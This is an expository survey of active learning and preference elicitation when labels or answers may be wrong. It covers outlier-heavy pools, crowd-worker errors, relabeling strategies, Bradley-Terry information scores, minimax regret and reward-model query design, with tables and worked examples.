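Huang and colleagues ran the first broad test of methods with agnostic guarantees in *Efficient and Parsimonious Agnostic Active Learning* (2015). They used 22 datasets of 1,000 to a million cases, with unaltered yes-or-no labels and budgets of 10 to 10,240 answers. They tested five active methods, including Beygelzimer and colleagues' weighting scheme and the new Active Cover, which requests labels less often where an answer would do little to identify the best hypothesis. The table shows how much each approach reduced the error, averaged over budgets, compared with passive learning at its default setting.

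| | Settings tuned for each dataset | One setting for all datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Five active methods | 14.7% to 16.1% | 7.2% to 9.5% |
| Passive learning | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Passive learning also has a setting to tune, so tuning improves it too. Choosing the questions therefore added five to seven percentage points with careful tuning and at most about two without it. Active Cover was the best method when tuned, but with a single setting it was the worst of the active methods and only matched passive learning. A real user's situation is closer to the right-hand column, because tuning for a new dataset takes labeled cases that the user doesn't have yet.

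Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, studied the same problem for someone who must choose one method in advance. They used three kinds of classifier and four collections of 3,775 to 10,662 short texts, such as movie reviews to sort into positive and negative. The learner started with labels for a random 2.5% of the pool, then used one of three acquisition functions until it had labels for 10% or 20%. Averaged over ten runs, active learning beat the random baseline in 39 of 64 comparisons (60.9%). In 75% of the combinations of classifier, dataset and budget, at least one acquisition function beat random choice, but not always the same one. Finding out which one works requires labelling a large random sample, which active learning is meant to avoid.

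Labels also tend to stay in use after the model they were collected for has been replaced. Lowell and colleagues found that training a classifier on data selected by a different model beat training on random data only 37.5% of the time. For example, a recurrent network told subjective from objective statements with 86.7% accuracy after training on a random fifth of the pool, 87.6% with data it had selected itself, and 85.8% with data selected by a convolutional network. The largest loss was on customer reviews, where a convolutional network reached 65.2% with data selected by a committee of recurrent networks, compared with 74.1% with random data. Active learning was more dependable for finding names of people and places in text, where the gains were under two points but mostly persisted when the model changed.

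*On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) cites Settles's 2009 warning that an actively chosen training set is tied to the model that chose it. The problem seems milder among transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that reusing actively chosen data between transformers is generally reasonable, and more so when the selection method leads different models to choose cases in a similar order.

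### Questions that no model could learn

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on answering questions about photographs, and found that none reliably beat random choice and some did worse. The experiments used five models and four datasets, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 examples. The learner began with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool and received another 10% in each round.

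To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked the probability it assigned to each question's correct answer. For 25% to 30% of the examples in one large dataset, that probability stayed low throughout training. Many of these questions required reading words in the picture or knowing what the emblem on a car stands for, which the models couldn't do. The team calls such groups *collective outliers*. The active methods selected them early and in large numbers, and moved on to easier questions only as fewer outliers remained. Random selection picked them only in proportion to their share of the pool.

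The team then removed examples for which the product of average confidence and variability was low, and reran the experiments. With half the pool removed, active methods needed, at best, a third to a half as many labels as random choice. The gain was smaller when the team removed a quarter of the pool, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This is good evidence that the pool caused the problem, but outliers can't account for everything the team removed. If outliers made up at most 30% of the pool, at least two-fifths of the discarded half were other examples. Some of these were probably very easy, since the product is also low for an example that a model gets right immediately and never doubts.

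Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, found a similar pattern in text. They trained a model to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The pool held 20,000 examples from each of three datasets, and the learner requested 4,000 labels in total. They tested the model on those three sources and on a fourth, MNLI, which was not in the pool. No active method consistently beat choosing examples at random on either test.

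They then removed the quarter of the pool with the lowest products. On MNLI, picking the most uncertain cases had scored 75.6% against 74.4% for random choice, a gap well within the variation between runs. After the removal, it scored 77.8% against 74.2%. The improvement was less clear on the familiar sources.

However, removing hard examples can reduce accuracy on difficult data. On the most difficult of the three sources, a model trained on medium and hard examples scored 39.1%, compared with 36.9% for one trained on easy and medium examples. Training on only the hardest examples gave 34% on the easiest source, about what guessing among three answers would give. Many of the hardest examples in the two easier sources had wrong labels or no clear answer, while those in the most difficult source more often had a right answer that took some work, such as calculating a person's age from a date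 of birth.

### Why the scores can't tell these cases apart

Most acquisition functions look only at the model's predictions, and several kinds of case produce the same uncertain prediction.

| Why the model is uncertain | What one more answer is worth |
|---|---|
| It has seen too few similar cases | A lot |
| An earlier answer about a similar case was wrong | Something, though correcting the earlier answer may be worth more |
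| The case has no clear answer | Little |
| The case requires something the model can't do | Almost nothing |
| The case doesn't belong to the task | Almost nothing |

Expected information gain should in theory avoid the third kind, because it gives a coin toss a score of zero. But the calculation assumes that some hypothesis in the class can answer the question. A network that can't read has no such hypothesis, which is another case of misspecification. Researchers usually approximate the score by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the predictions differ. If each version predicts a different word for the sign in the photograph, the score is high. It can stay high after hundreds of similar questions, because the network doesn't learn to read from the answers.

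Karamcheti and colleagues found that methods that select for variety also picked the outliers, since a strange question is by definition unlike the ones already asked.

### Wrong labels where they matter most

Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and tissue samples, using labels from a simulated respondent who gave a random wrong label 30% of the time. Uncertainty sampling beat random choice when the labels were clean, but could do worse than random choice when some were wrong.

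This respondent errs equally often on every case, so both methods receive the same share of wrong labels, but each wrong label matters more in active learning. An actively chosen case lies near the model's dividing line, so a wrong label there moves the line, while the same mistake on a typical digit has little effect because many similar digits have correct labels.

Real people err more often on the cases that an active learner picks. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, hired nine or ten people per dataset to label 3,000 texts each. The workers could decline to answer. The table, calculated from the paper's averages, gives the share of queries that came back with a correct label when a randomly chosen worker answered.

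| Texts | Random choice | Most uncertain texts |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | 71% | 66% |
| Complaints about financial products | 72% | 67% |
| Movie plots | 57% | 50% |

These results are averages over only three runs, so each gap is a rough estimate, but all three gaps are in the same direction. A benchmark that flips labels at random leaves out this effect and probably overstates how well active learning performs.

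The workers' errors weren't independent either. All ten workers gave the wrong label to 89 of the 3,000 news stories. If each had erred independently a quarter of the time, all ten would have mislabeled only about one story in a million.

### Asking again, or leaving the answer out

One remedy is to use part of the budget to check old answers. Forhad and Shi fit a simple classifier to the network's internal features and flag cases close to its dividing line as suspicious. They also flag cases whose label differs from those of their neighbors. The same respondent then labels the flagged cases again. The total budget stays the same, so each check means one fewer new case.

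Late in training, targeted checks gave 95% accuracy on digits, compared with 88% for random checks. On clothing it was 74% against 69%, and on everyday objects 47% against 43%. With only 10% of labels wrong, the choice of what to check hardly affected accuracy. In another test on digits, the respondent made patterned mistakes, such as calling a 7 a 1. Accuracy ended at 70% with no checks, 74% with random checks and 85% with targeted checks. ActiveLab, an existing method that weighs checking old cases against labeling new ones, finished at 84% and was ahead of targeted checks for part of the run.

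These errors followed a pattern but apparently weren't persistent, since the simulated respondent can label a 7 correctly when asked a second time. So the results support relabeling for slips and for patterned errors that don't recur every time.

Asking a different person is a more demanding test, which Totakura and colleagues ran with their crowd workers. They compared eight methods, each of which started with 500 correct labels and spent 100 units in each of ten rounds. More accurate workers cost more. On the movie plots, where workers did worst, the best method bought several opinions on each text. It labeled only about four texts per round, three of them correctly, and did significantly better than random choice (p = 0.01). The worst method was designed to find the single best worker for each text, and it labeled about 28 texts per round, 13 of them correctly. Some of the best method's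 advantage may come from adding fewer wrong labels to the 500 correct ones.

The results on the other two datasets were less clear. On news stories, accuracy barely changed from its initial value of nearly 89%, and the leading methods' advantage over random choice wasn't significant at the main budget (p between 0.08 and 0.13), though it was at three other budgets. On the complaints, ActiveLab beat random choice, but the paper's claim that every method was significantly better than random choice conflicts with the p-value of 0.47 it reports for uncertainty sampling. No method was best on all three datasets. Collecting more labels also can't correct an error that every worker makes.

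The alternative is to leave out suspicious answers and ask about something similar instead. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall, 2025) presents such a method for budgets of only a few labels per class. It builds on methods that choose typical cases and treat each one as covering its neighbors, so that the next query goes elsewhere. When a label is wrong, these methods move on from a region they haven't learned about. The new method regularly checks its labels with a simple classifier, sets aside the ones that look wrong and marks their regions as uncovered, so it will sample there again.

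The team tested this on two image collections with 20%, 50% or 80% of labels replaced at random, and on one where 40.2% of the labels from real people were wrong. Filtering during selection generally improved on the original methods. The improvement shrank when both versions had the same number of training examples, so part of it came from keeping more usable labels. With the human labels, the gain was small, and the best version was designed to return less often to regions with many suspected errors. Human mistakes cluster around confusing images, so a learner that keeps trying to get a clean label there can waste much of its labeling budget.

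Shafir and colleagues expect a respondent to repeat a mistake, so they don't ask about the same image twice. Forhad and Shi assume the respondent won't repeat it. The better remedy therefore depends on whether respondents repeat their mistakes, which a user can check by asking a small random set of questions twice.

### Unfamiliar and lopsided pools

Shifted inputs cause trouble for active learning even when every label is right. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) tested models that predict the energy of chemical compounds. In its hardest test, the models had to make predictions for compounds containing fluorine after training without any. Over five runs, choosing the compounds with the most uncertain predictions never beat choosing at random, whichever estimate of uncertainty was used. Calibrating the estimates didn't help, because the correction multiplied them all by the same factor,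 which left their order unchanged. Choosing by uncertainty depends on ranking predictions by how wrong they are likely to be, which is hard to do for inputs unlike the training data.

Active learning works better when the pool is merely imbalanced. If 5% of the images from a production line show a defect, 100 random images contain about five defective ones, so a learner that can find more has an advantage. Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026), in *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, varied the share of defective images in the pool separately from the share in the test set. Choosing images the model was unsure about, or a varied set of images, typically worked better than choosing at random, even in very imbalanced pools. The benefit was smaller when the pool and test set had very different shares of defective images. Such differences are common in factories,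 which often store mainly the images that look defective and then use the model on products that are nearly all free of defects.

Some pools contain cases that don't belong to the task, and ordinary methods can use many of their label requests on them. *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (Lyuo, 2026) first filters out images that probably belong to unknown classes, then looks for informative ones among the rest. It reports better accuracy than earlier methods on four collections of images and 3D shapes. *Revisiting Unknowns* (Zong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) follows a similar order but also trains the model on the irrelevant cases that get through, so that it learns to recognize them. Both methods rely on irrelevant cases looking different from relevant ones, and an ambiguous case within the task usually won't look different.

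Another common precaution is to choose a varied set of examples to label. Longpre, Reisler and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Over Multiple Domains in Natural Language Tasks*, found that drawing examples from a diverse mix of sources was important for question answering and sentiment analysis. But a recent review, *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), cites a method based purely on diversity that needed exactly as many labels as random choice. The review concludes that active methods can match or fall below the random baseline when they start with very few labels, use large batches or face a distribution shift, and it calls leaving out that baseline a critical flaw. It also recommends keeping a representative test set separate from the examples chosen by active learning. The randomly chosen test labels don't improve the model, but users need them to tell whether active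 learning is working.

### What changes when there is no true label

Every accuracy figure in these experiments depends on the official labels, which can be doubtful even for news stories. All ten workers disagreed with the official label on 89 stories. One of these reported that currency traders were pessimistic about the dollar. Its official label was world news, but nine workers reasonably chose business, and one chose sports.

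Preferences have no answer key. Researchers can check whether a model predicts choices it hasn't seen, but a model that copies people's bias toward longer texts will also score well. Benchmarks of this kind can show that a method handles occasional mistakes, or that it wastes questions on cases it can't learn, but not that it has separated what people want from the mistakes they make consistently.

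The remedies also become riskier. If a customer pays up to $15 but always refuses the $9 jar, her refusal conflicts with her answers at slightly lower and higher prices, so a filter would discard a true answer as an error. If the shop pooled several customers' opinions, the others would outvote her. Asking her again would show that the refusal wasn't a slip, but she would also keep refusing if she had misread the jar's label. The shop would have to ask a different question, such as why she refused the jar, to tell a dislike from a misunderstanding.

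## Methods for choosing comparisons when answers may be wrong

In preference learning, a person usually says which of two options they like better, so the algorithm has to select pairs rather than single cases. The pairs that seem most informative in theory are often the hardest for people to judge.

### What one comparison reveals

Suppose a customer's utility for a jar is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight. Write θ for the list of weights and z for the difference in features between jar A and jar B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she chooses A with probability p = σ(θ·z). Let y be 1 if she chooses A and 0 if she chooses B. The log of the probability of her answer is

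y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

and its slope with respect to θ is (y − p)z. A steep slope means that the answer strongly favors some weights over others close by. The average of the squared slope is the *Fisher information*:

I(θ) = E[(y − p)²] zzᵀ = p(1 − p) zzᵀ

Here zzᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of the feature differences. Information from separate answers adds up, and more information lets a learner estimate the weights more precisely.

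The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the customer is equally likely to choose either jar. It falls to 0.20 when one jar has a 73% chance, to 0.10 at 88% and to 0.045 at 95%. For the same z, a comparison with a 95% favorite therefore gives less than a fifth as much information as a tie. Answers to near-ties are the noisiest, but their probabilities also change fastest as the weights change, which more than makes up for the noise.

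The other factor, zzᵀ, is larger when the jars differ more, so the most useful near-ties are trade-offs between very different jars. If both weights are 1 and the jars differ only by 0.1 in sweetness, one answer gives 0.0025 units of information about the weight on sweetness. If instead one jar is sweeter by 1 and the other is cheaper by 1, the answer gives 0.25 units, 100 times as much.

The Stanford slides give a score that also takes into account what the learner already knows:

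score(z) = log( 1 + p(1 − p) zᵀΣz )

Σ describes the learner's remaining uncertainty about the weights, so a pair scores low if it repeats a trade-off that earlier answers have settled. Choosing the pair with the highest score is a form of *D-optimal design*, which shrinks the volume of that uncertainty.

All of this assumes that people's choices follow the logistic curve even when two options are very close. If a customer guesses whenever the utilities differ by less than some amount, her answers to near-ties provide no information about small changes in the weights, even though the formula gives those questions its highest value.

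### Questions that are easy to answer

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) criticize *volume removal*, a popular score for choosing comparisons. Their example is a robot that needs to know how fast its user would like it to move, from 0 to 10 meters per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better could halve the possibilities, but few users could tell these speeds apart.

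Volume removal depends only on how evenly the learner's overall prediction splits between the possible answers. The table compares it with expected information gain for two equally probable hypotheses.

| Chance of choosing A under each hypothesis | Uncertainty about the answer | Volume-removal score | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |

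If a person has a 50% chance of picking the first option under both hypotheses about their preferences, their answer doesn't help tell which hypothesis is right. If the chances are 90% under one and 10% under the other, a person with either set of preferences would find the choice fairly easy, and their answer shows which set is more likely.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the user the same option twice gets the highest possible volume-removal score. Volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to stop at a different pair. Information gain gives two identical options a score of zero, its minimum, and takes about as much computation as volume removal. In simulations, the robot learned faster with information gain, and people who tried both methods found its questions easier to answer.

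Questions get harder as the learner narrows down the weights, because information gain becomes roughly proportional to Fisher information, which favors near-ties. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add a stopping rule. The designer sets a minimum information gain for each question, in bits, and the robot stops when no question's expected gain exceeds its minimum. The designer still has to decide how many bits justify a minute of the user's time.

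Choosing questions by information gain avoids hard ones only if the learner's model predicts which questions are hard. If the model uses a 5% error rate for every pair, the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 scores 0.71 bits, the most any question can score.

### The cost of a wrong error rate

A learner that assumes 5% errors treats each answer as 19:1 evidence for the hypotheses that agree with it. If the person actually errs 30% of the time, each answer is only 7:3 evidence.

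A learner that overestimates the error rate asks more questions than it needs to, but one that underestimates it can become confident in the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the learner is deciding between two equally probable hypotheses and stops when it is 99% sure. If it assumes 5% of answers are wrong, it stops once one hypothesis has two more answers in its favor than the other, because it calculates the odds as 361 to 1. If 30% are actually wrong, the odds are only 5.4 to 1, and it picks the wrong hypothesis about 16% of the time. If the learner instead assumes 30% errors when the real rate is 5%, it waits for a lead of six answers. It then almost never picks the wrong hypothesis, but it needs 6.7 answers on average, compared with 2.2 if it had assumed the correct rate.

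*Active Preference-based Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) tested a related mistake. Simulated users compared a language model's responses by weighing three qualities, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. The weights added up to 1, and a separate number set how reliably a user chose the response with the higher utility. This reliability was 5, which produced about 10% wrong answers for a chat assistant and 20% for summaries. One learner updated its beliefs with the logistic curve but assumed a reliability of 1. The other used Nowak's reweighting with an assumed error rate of 30%. The table shows how often each learner mispredicted the user's true preference after 20 answers.

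| Task and way of learning | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant, logistic curve | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Assistant, 30% error rate | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Summaries, logistic curve | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Summaries, 30% error rate | 11.6% | 5.8% |

On summaries, choosing the questions nearly doubled the logistic learner's error and halved the other learner's. The logistic learner was set for a much less decisive user. Because its weights had to add up to 1, they could not all grow to fit the user's consistent answers, and they moved toward extreme values instead. A learner with the right reliability setting would not have this problem, though Oh and colleagues present it as a reason to avoid the logistic update. The table also covers only one simulated user's weights per task.

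### Estimating the error rate along with the preferences

A learner can avoid fixing the error rate in advance by keeping a weight for every combination of hypothesis and error rate. If m of n answers contradict a hypothesis, its combination with error rate r gets a weight proportional to

r^m (1 − r)^(n−m)

If the best hypothesis conflicts with six of 20 answers, those answers are about 650 times as likely under an error rate of 30% as under a rate of 5%. If it conflicts with one of five answers, they are less than twice as likely. The error rate is therefore most uncertain at the start, when a wrong setting can lead the learner to choose poor questions.

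An efficient learner also skips most of the questions whose answers could conflict. Repeating a few questions gives a more direct estimate of the error rate r, because two answers to the same question disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), which is 9.5% at r = 5% and 42% at r = 30%. Repetition can't detect persistent errors, which recur each time the same question is asked.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the overall size of the weights measures how reliably a person answers, so a learner that allows weights of any size estimates preferences and reliability together. But a perfect tie stays a tie if every weight doubles, so comparing tied options gives no information about reliability. Information about the overall size of the weights peaks for pairs in which one option has about a 92% chance of being chosen. Comparing only near-ties therefore gives little evidence of how reliable the person is.

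### Planning for the worst case

Some methods don't use probabilities. They keep every utility function that agrees with the answers and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose a shop stocks three jars, and a customer's utility for each jar is w times its taste score plus (1 − w) times its cheapness score, where w can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Jar | Taste | Cheapness | Utility |
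|---|---|---|---|
| Heather | 1 | 0 | w |
| Clover | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Blend | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |

The *maximum regret* of a jar is the most utility the customer could lose by getting it instead of her favorite. It is 1 for heather, since she may care only about price, and 1 for the blend, since she may care only about taste. For clover it is 0.4. *Minimax regret* means choosing the jar with the lowest maximum regret, here clover. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) outlines how Boutilier and colleagues turned this rule into a way of asking questions:

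1. Find the option with the lowest maximum regret, and stop if that regret is small enough.
2. Otherwise, ask a question that could lower it, such as a comparison with the option that would beat it in the worst case.
3. Discard every utility function that disagrees with the answer, and return to step 1.

The learner first asks the customer to compare clover with heather. If she chooses clover, w is at most 0.6. If she also prefers clover to the blend, w is at least 0.4. Clover is then the best jar for every remaining value of w, so the learner can stop without knowing w exactly. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) applies the same criterion to utilities in which features can interact. For example, sweetness might matter more in an expensive jar.

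A single wrong answer invalidates the guarantee. Suppose a customer cares only about price but mistakenly chooses heather over clover. The learner infers that w is at least 0.6 and recommends heather. It calculates a maximum regret of zero, but her actual regret is 1, the largest possible.

Researchers in marketing and operations research have made this approach more tolerant of errors. They represent the possible utility functions as a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and each answer rules out part of it. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reviews the main versions. Toubia and colleagues choose questions that shrink the region as much as possible, then recommend the option that suits a utility function at its centre. To allow for errors, their 2007 method uses a mixture of polyhedra, but the number of polyhedra grows very quickly as answers are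 added. Bertsimas and O'Hair instead assume a limit on how many answers are wrong.

Vayanos and colleagues restrict the errors themselves, for instance by limiting their total size, which works well for close calls but badly for careless clicks. Suppose the shop allows a total error of 0.2 in utility. When a customer chooses heather over clover, the shop then keeps every w of at least 0.4 instead of 0.6. A customer with w = 0.5, for whom clover is better by 0.1, stays in the region despite choosing wrongly. The customer who cares only about price is excluded, because her mistaken choice was an error of 0.6. A limit on the number of errors would keep both customers in the region, but the shop couldn't rule out anything after a single answer.

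Vayanos and colleagues also choose questions by how much they improve the final recommendation in the worst case, rather than by how much they reveal about the utility function. Their motivating problem was allocating scarce housing in Los Angeles, where officials can choose between two policies more easily than they can state how much efficiency they would give up for fairness. An agency may need a fixed questionnaire because it has no computer on hand or wants to compare people's answers. Planning one is hard because ten questions can be answered in 1,024 ways, and each may require a different recommendation. In tests on synthetic data, the new methods beat earlier ones on worst-case rank, regret and utility, which they were designed to improve.

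### Counting contradictions

Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, propose a simpler way to tolerate errors. Their learner draws several thousand sets of weights at random and counts how many answers each set contradicts. It treats a set as plausible if its count is within two of the lowest, and asks about pairs of options that each score highest under some plausible set. It stops when the same option scores highest under every plausible set.

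The team compared this method with minimax regret and with Bayesian elicitation, which reweights the utility functions and asks the question expected to improve the recommendation most. Each simulated respondent had a single favorite among 1,000 options and an independent 10% chance of answering each question wrong. The table shows the average number of questions each method asked and how often it found the favorite, over 100 simulated respondents per row.

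| Features per option | Minimax regret | Bayesian elicitation | Counting contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 questions, 60% | 12 questions, 97% | 11 questions, 100% |
| 4 | 8 questions, 34% | 18 questions, 99% | 22 questions, 100% |
| 5 | 12 questions, 34% | 26 questions, 97% | 30 questions, 97% |
| 6 | 17 questions, 28% | 36 questions, 100% | 36 questions, 100% |

Minimax regret's success rate is roughly the chance that every answer was right, which falls from 59% for five questions to 17% for 17. It stopped as soon as its recommendation looked safe, so part of the gap between it and the other two methods reflects its asking fewer questions. The other two did about equally well, but counting took 0.04 seconds per question and the Bayesian method took 3 to 6 seconds.

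Counting also removes some of the need to know the error rate. If every answer has the same chance of being wrong and all the hypotheses start equally probable, the hypothesis with the fewest contradictions is the most probable for any error rate below 50%. The error rate matters only for deciding when to stop. Escamocher and colleagues discard a set of weights once it has three more contradictions than the best one. At a 10% error rate, that lead gives odds of 729:1 in favor of the best set, but at 25% the odds are only 27:1. In a test with four features and 10,000 sets of weights, the method found the favorite every time at error rates up to 15%, then 94% of the time at 20% and 88% at 25%. Requiring a larger lead would help at the higher rates but would take more questions.

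### When the respondent is unsure

A forced choice between two equally good jars produces a coin toss. If the customer can say "about equal," the same question shows that the difference in utility is probably small. Bıyık and colleagues include this option in their method. One way to model it is to assume that she names a favorite only when it seems better by some margin δ. Write d for the utility of A minus that of B. Then

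P(A) = σ(d − δ), P(B) = σ(−d − δ)

and "about equal" has the remaining probability. With δ = 1, she says "about equal" 46% of the time when d = 0 and 10% of the time when d = 3. Suppose the learner has two equally probable hypotheses, one with d = 0 and the other with d = 3. A forced choice gives it 0.21 bits on average, and the question with the extra option gives 0.31. This gain depends on people using the option as modeled. A customer who says "about equal" to finish sooner would make the learner think that she likes every jar equally.

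Sometimes a person can't answer yet because she hasn't decided what the question means. For example, someone sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball may not know where to put a page selling basketball jerseys. After seeing several such pages, she may settle on a rule and apply it from then on. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Vartanian and colleagues, 2016) models this process. The respondent says "I don't know" to every question in an undecided region until she makes up her mind, which has a fixed probability of happening at each question. If that probability is 5%, she will need about 20 questions on average.

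The learner discards no hypotheses after an "I don't know." If answers can also be wrong, it keeps a wider range of hypotheses as the share of unanswered questions rises. The proofs show that, in the worst case, the number of extra questions is roughly proportional to the number of undecided regions multiplied by the average number of questions the person answering needs to make up her mind.

How many extra questions the respondent's indecision causes depends on where the undecided region lies. In one simulation, the learner had to find a threshold at 0.5. When the respondent was undecided between 0.4 and 0.6, the number of extra questions grew with the average time she took to decide. When she was undecided between 0.7 and 0.9, it made little difference, because the learner soon had no reason to ask about that range. In a second simulation, the learner had to tell handwritten 5s from other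 digits. If the respondent was slow to decide about 3s, which look like 5s, active learning could need as many answers as passive learning. If she was slow to decide about 1s, active learning kept a large advantage.

Preference questions probably resemble the harder cases, because an efficient learner selects trade-offs that the person might decide either way, and she may never have thought about those.

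### Voting before discarding anything

The methods so far mostly assume utilities that add up a few known features. In *hypothesis space batch cutting*, introduced by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, the utility functions are neural networks that score a robot's movements. The method works in batches:

1. Find 16 networks that have passed every earlier batch.
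2. Use their average score to plan new movements, and cut these into short clips.
3. Pick ten pairs of clips on which the networks disagree. At least five of the 16 must favor each clip.
4. Ask the respondent about all ten pairs. Each network gets one vote for every answer it agrees with.
5. Discard the networks with too few votes. If the designer allows for 20% wrong answers, a network needs eight votes out of ten.

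If the designer allows for no errors, a single wrong answer eliminates the right network. With an allowance of 20%, the right network survives as long as no batch contains more than two wrong answers. There are too many possible networks to list, so the program searches for survivors by gradually adjusting the networks' parameters, then removes any that fail the exact vote.

The table shows results for three simulated robots and four rates of wrong answers. Each cell gives two scores, as percentages of the score that the same planner got with the true reward function. The first is for an ordinary reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is for batch cutting.

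| Task | No errors | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | 96 / 93 | 68 / 92 | 35 / 88 | 29 / 75 |
| Walking | 94 / 97 | 89 / 93 | 85 / 95 | 59 / 88 |
| Humanoid standing up | 51 / 64 | 41 / 70 | 40 / 56 | 33 / 51 |

These are averages over five runs. Batch cutting also did better on tasks where a robot hand turned a cube or a toy bunny and where a four-legged robot stood up on its hind legs. Tolerating errors required more answers. The walking task used 800 comparisons when every answer was right and 1,200 when 20% were wrong.

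Both methods chose pairs on which their networks disagreed, so the table mainly compares two ways of learning from answers that may be wrong. The simulated respondent was as likely to be wrong about an obvious choice as about a close one. The Bradley–Terry loss treats a mistake on an obvious choice as almost impossible, so each one has a large effect on the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had dealt with this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Xie and colleagues didn't test a loss that assumes some answers are random, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from voting.

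The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. In the main tests, the allowance matched the true error rate, and the program flipped the same share of answers in every batch. Real errors aren't spread so evenly. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten contains more than two errors 32% of the time. Raising the allowance to 30% lowers that figure to 12%, but the right network would survive all 80 batches only about once in 30,000 attempts. With the same allowance and the same number of answers split into eight batches of 100, it would survive about 95% of the time.

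The robot needs only a good enough network, which may be why batches of 5 to 20 gave similar results. In tests on the walking task with 20% errors, allowing for 30% did little harm, but allowing for none made performance much worse. Xie and colleagues also use the disagreement coefficient to bound the number of questions needed, but only when every answer is right.

### Finding out which option is better

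A reward model often needs to rank responses but not to measure exactly how much better one is than another. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that standard experimental design overlooks this. D-optimal design reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights, and G-optimal design shrinks the widest confidence interval for any pair. Both account for an interval's width but not its location.

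Suppose a learner is confident that the difference in utility for one pair of responses lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and for another pair between −0.2 and 0.4. G-optimal design asks about the first pair because its interval is wider. But the learner already knows which response is better there, since the whole interval is above zero. The second pair is still open. Zhao and Jun score each pair by its *remaining uncertainty*:

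RU(z) = D(z) − |θ̂·z|

D(z) is half the width of the interval, and θ̂·z is the estimated difference in utility. The first pair scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the second scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the learner asks about the second pair. D(z) resembles the score used in G-optimal design, and subtracting the estimated difference favors pairs with similar estimated utilities, as uncertainty sampling does.

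The greedy rule can need far fewer answers than G-optimal design. Suppose each of 100 pairs depends on its own feature, and the utilities differ by 1 in 99 of the pairs and by 0.1 in the last. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, G-optimal design needs 100/0.1² = 10,000 answers, because every pair is queried until the hardest is settled. The greedy rule needs 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

Zhao and Jun's main guarantee is for a different algorithm, which plans its questions in rounds and drops each pair once it has settled which response is better. The number of answers it needs depends mainly on

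ρ* = min over λ of max over z of zᵀH⁻¹z / (θ·z)²

Here λ is the share of questions asked about each pair, and H is the Fisher information per answer under that split. The numerator measures how uncertain the estimated difference in utility is, and the denominator is the square of the true difference. Halving the true difference therefore quadruples the precision needed. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered the worst case, while this one depends on how close the utilities are in the actual pairs.

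They also prove a lower bound for any method that must rank every pair correctly with high probability. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term in their guarantee is at most 2.8 times this bound when utilities differ by at most 3, and at most 19 times when they differ by up to 5.

The guarantee is a poor guide to practical budgets. For 100 pairs with 15 features and 95% confidence, the formula for the warm-up phase alone gives about five million answers. The algorithm must then ask every question from its main rounds again, because its confidence bound holds only if the choice of questions doesn't depend on earlier answers. For a simulation of that size, Zhao and Jun used a simpler version with 75 warm-up answers, which settled more pairs than five other methods after both 10,048 and 20,000 answers. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept asking about close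 pairs that all involved the same trade-off. But the measure of success was a confidence test much like the one the new method is designed to pass, and even the smaller budget is about 100 answers per pair.

They tested the greedy rule on the Anthropic helpful and harmless dataset, which contains pairs of real chatbot responses with a human choice for each pair. Gemma 2, a small language model, turned the responses into lists of numbers, and the learner fitted only a linear score to predict choices from those numbers. It chose 50 pairs at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule led to more accurate predictions of held-out choices than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving, and uncertainty sampling nearly caught up after a slow start.

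They then used the scores to pick the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models both rated the greedy rule's picks above those of all five alternatives at each of three budgets. The advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. Because the evaluators were also reward models, any bias they share with the people who labeled the dataset would raise the ratings of picks that reflect it.

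The dataset has one fixed answer per pair, so if that answer was a mistake, the learner can't find out by asking again. The theory instead assumes that each repeated question gets a new answer with an independent chance of error. Unless other pairs provide information about the same trade-off, a close pair can require more than a thousand answers, which is more than anyone would give to one question.

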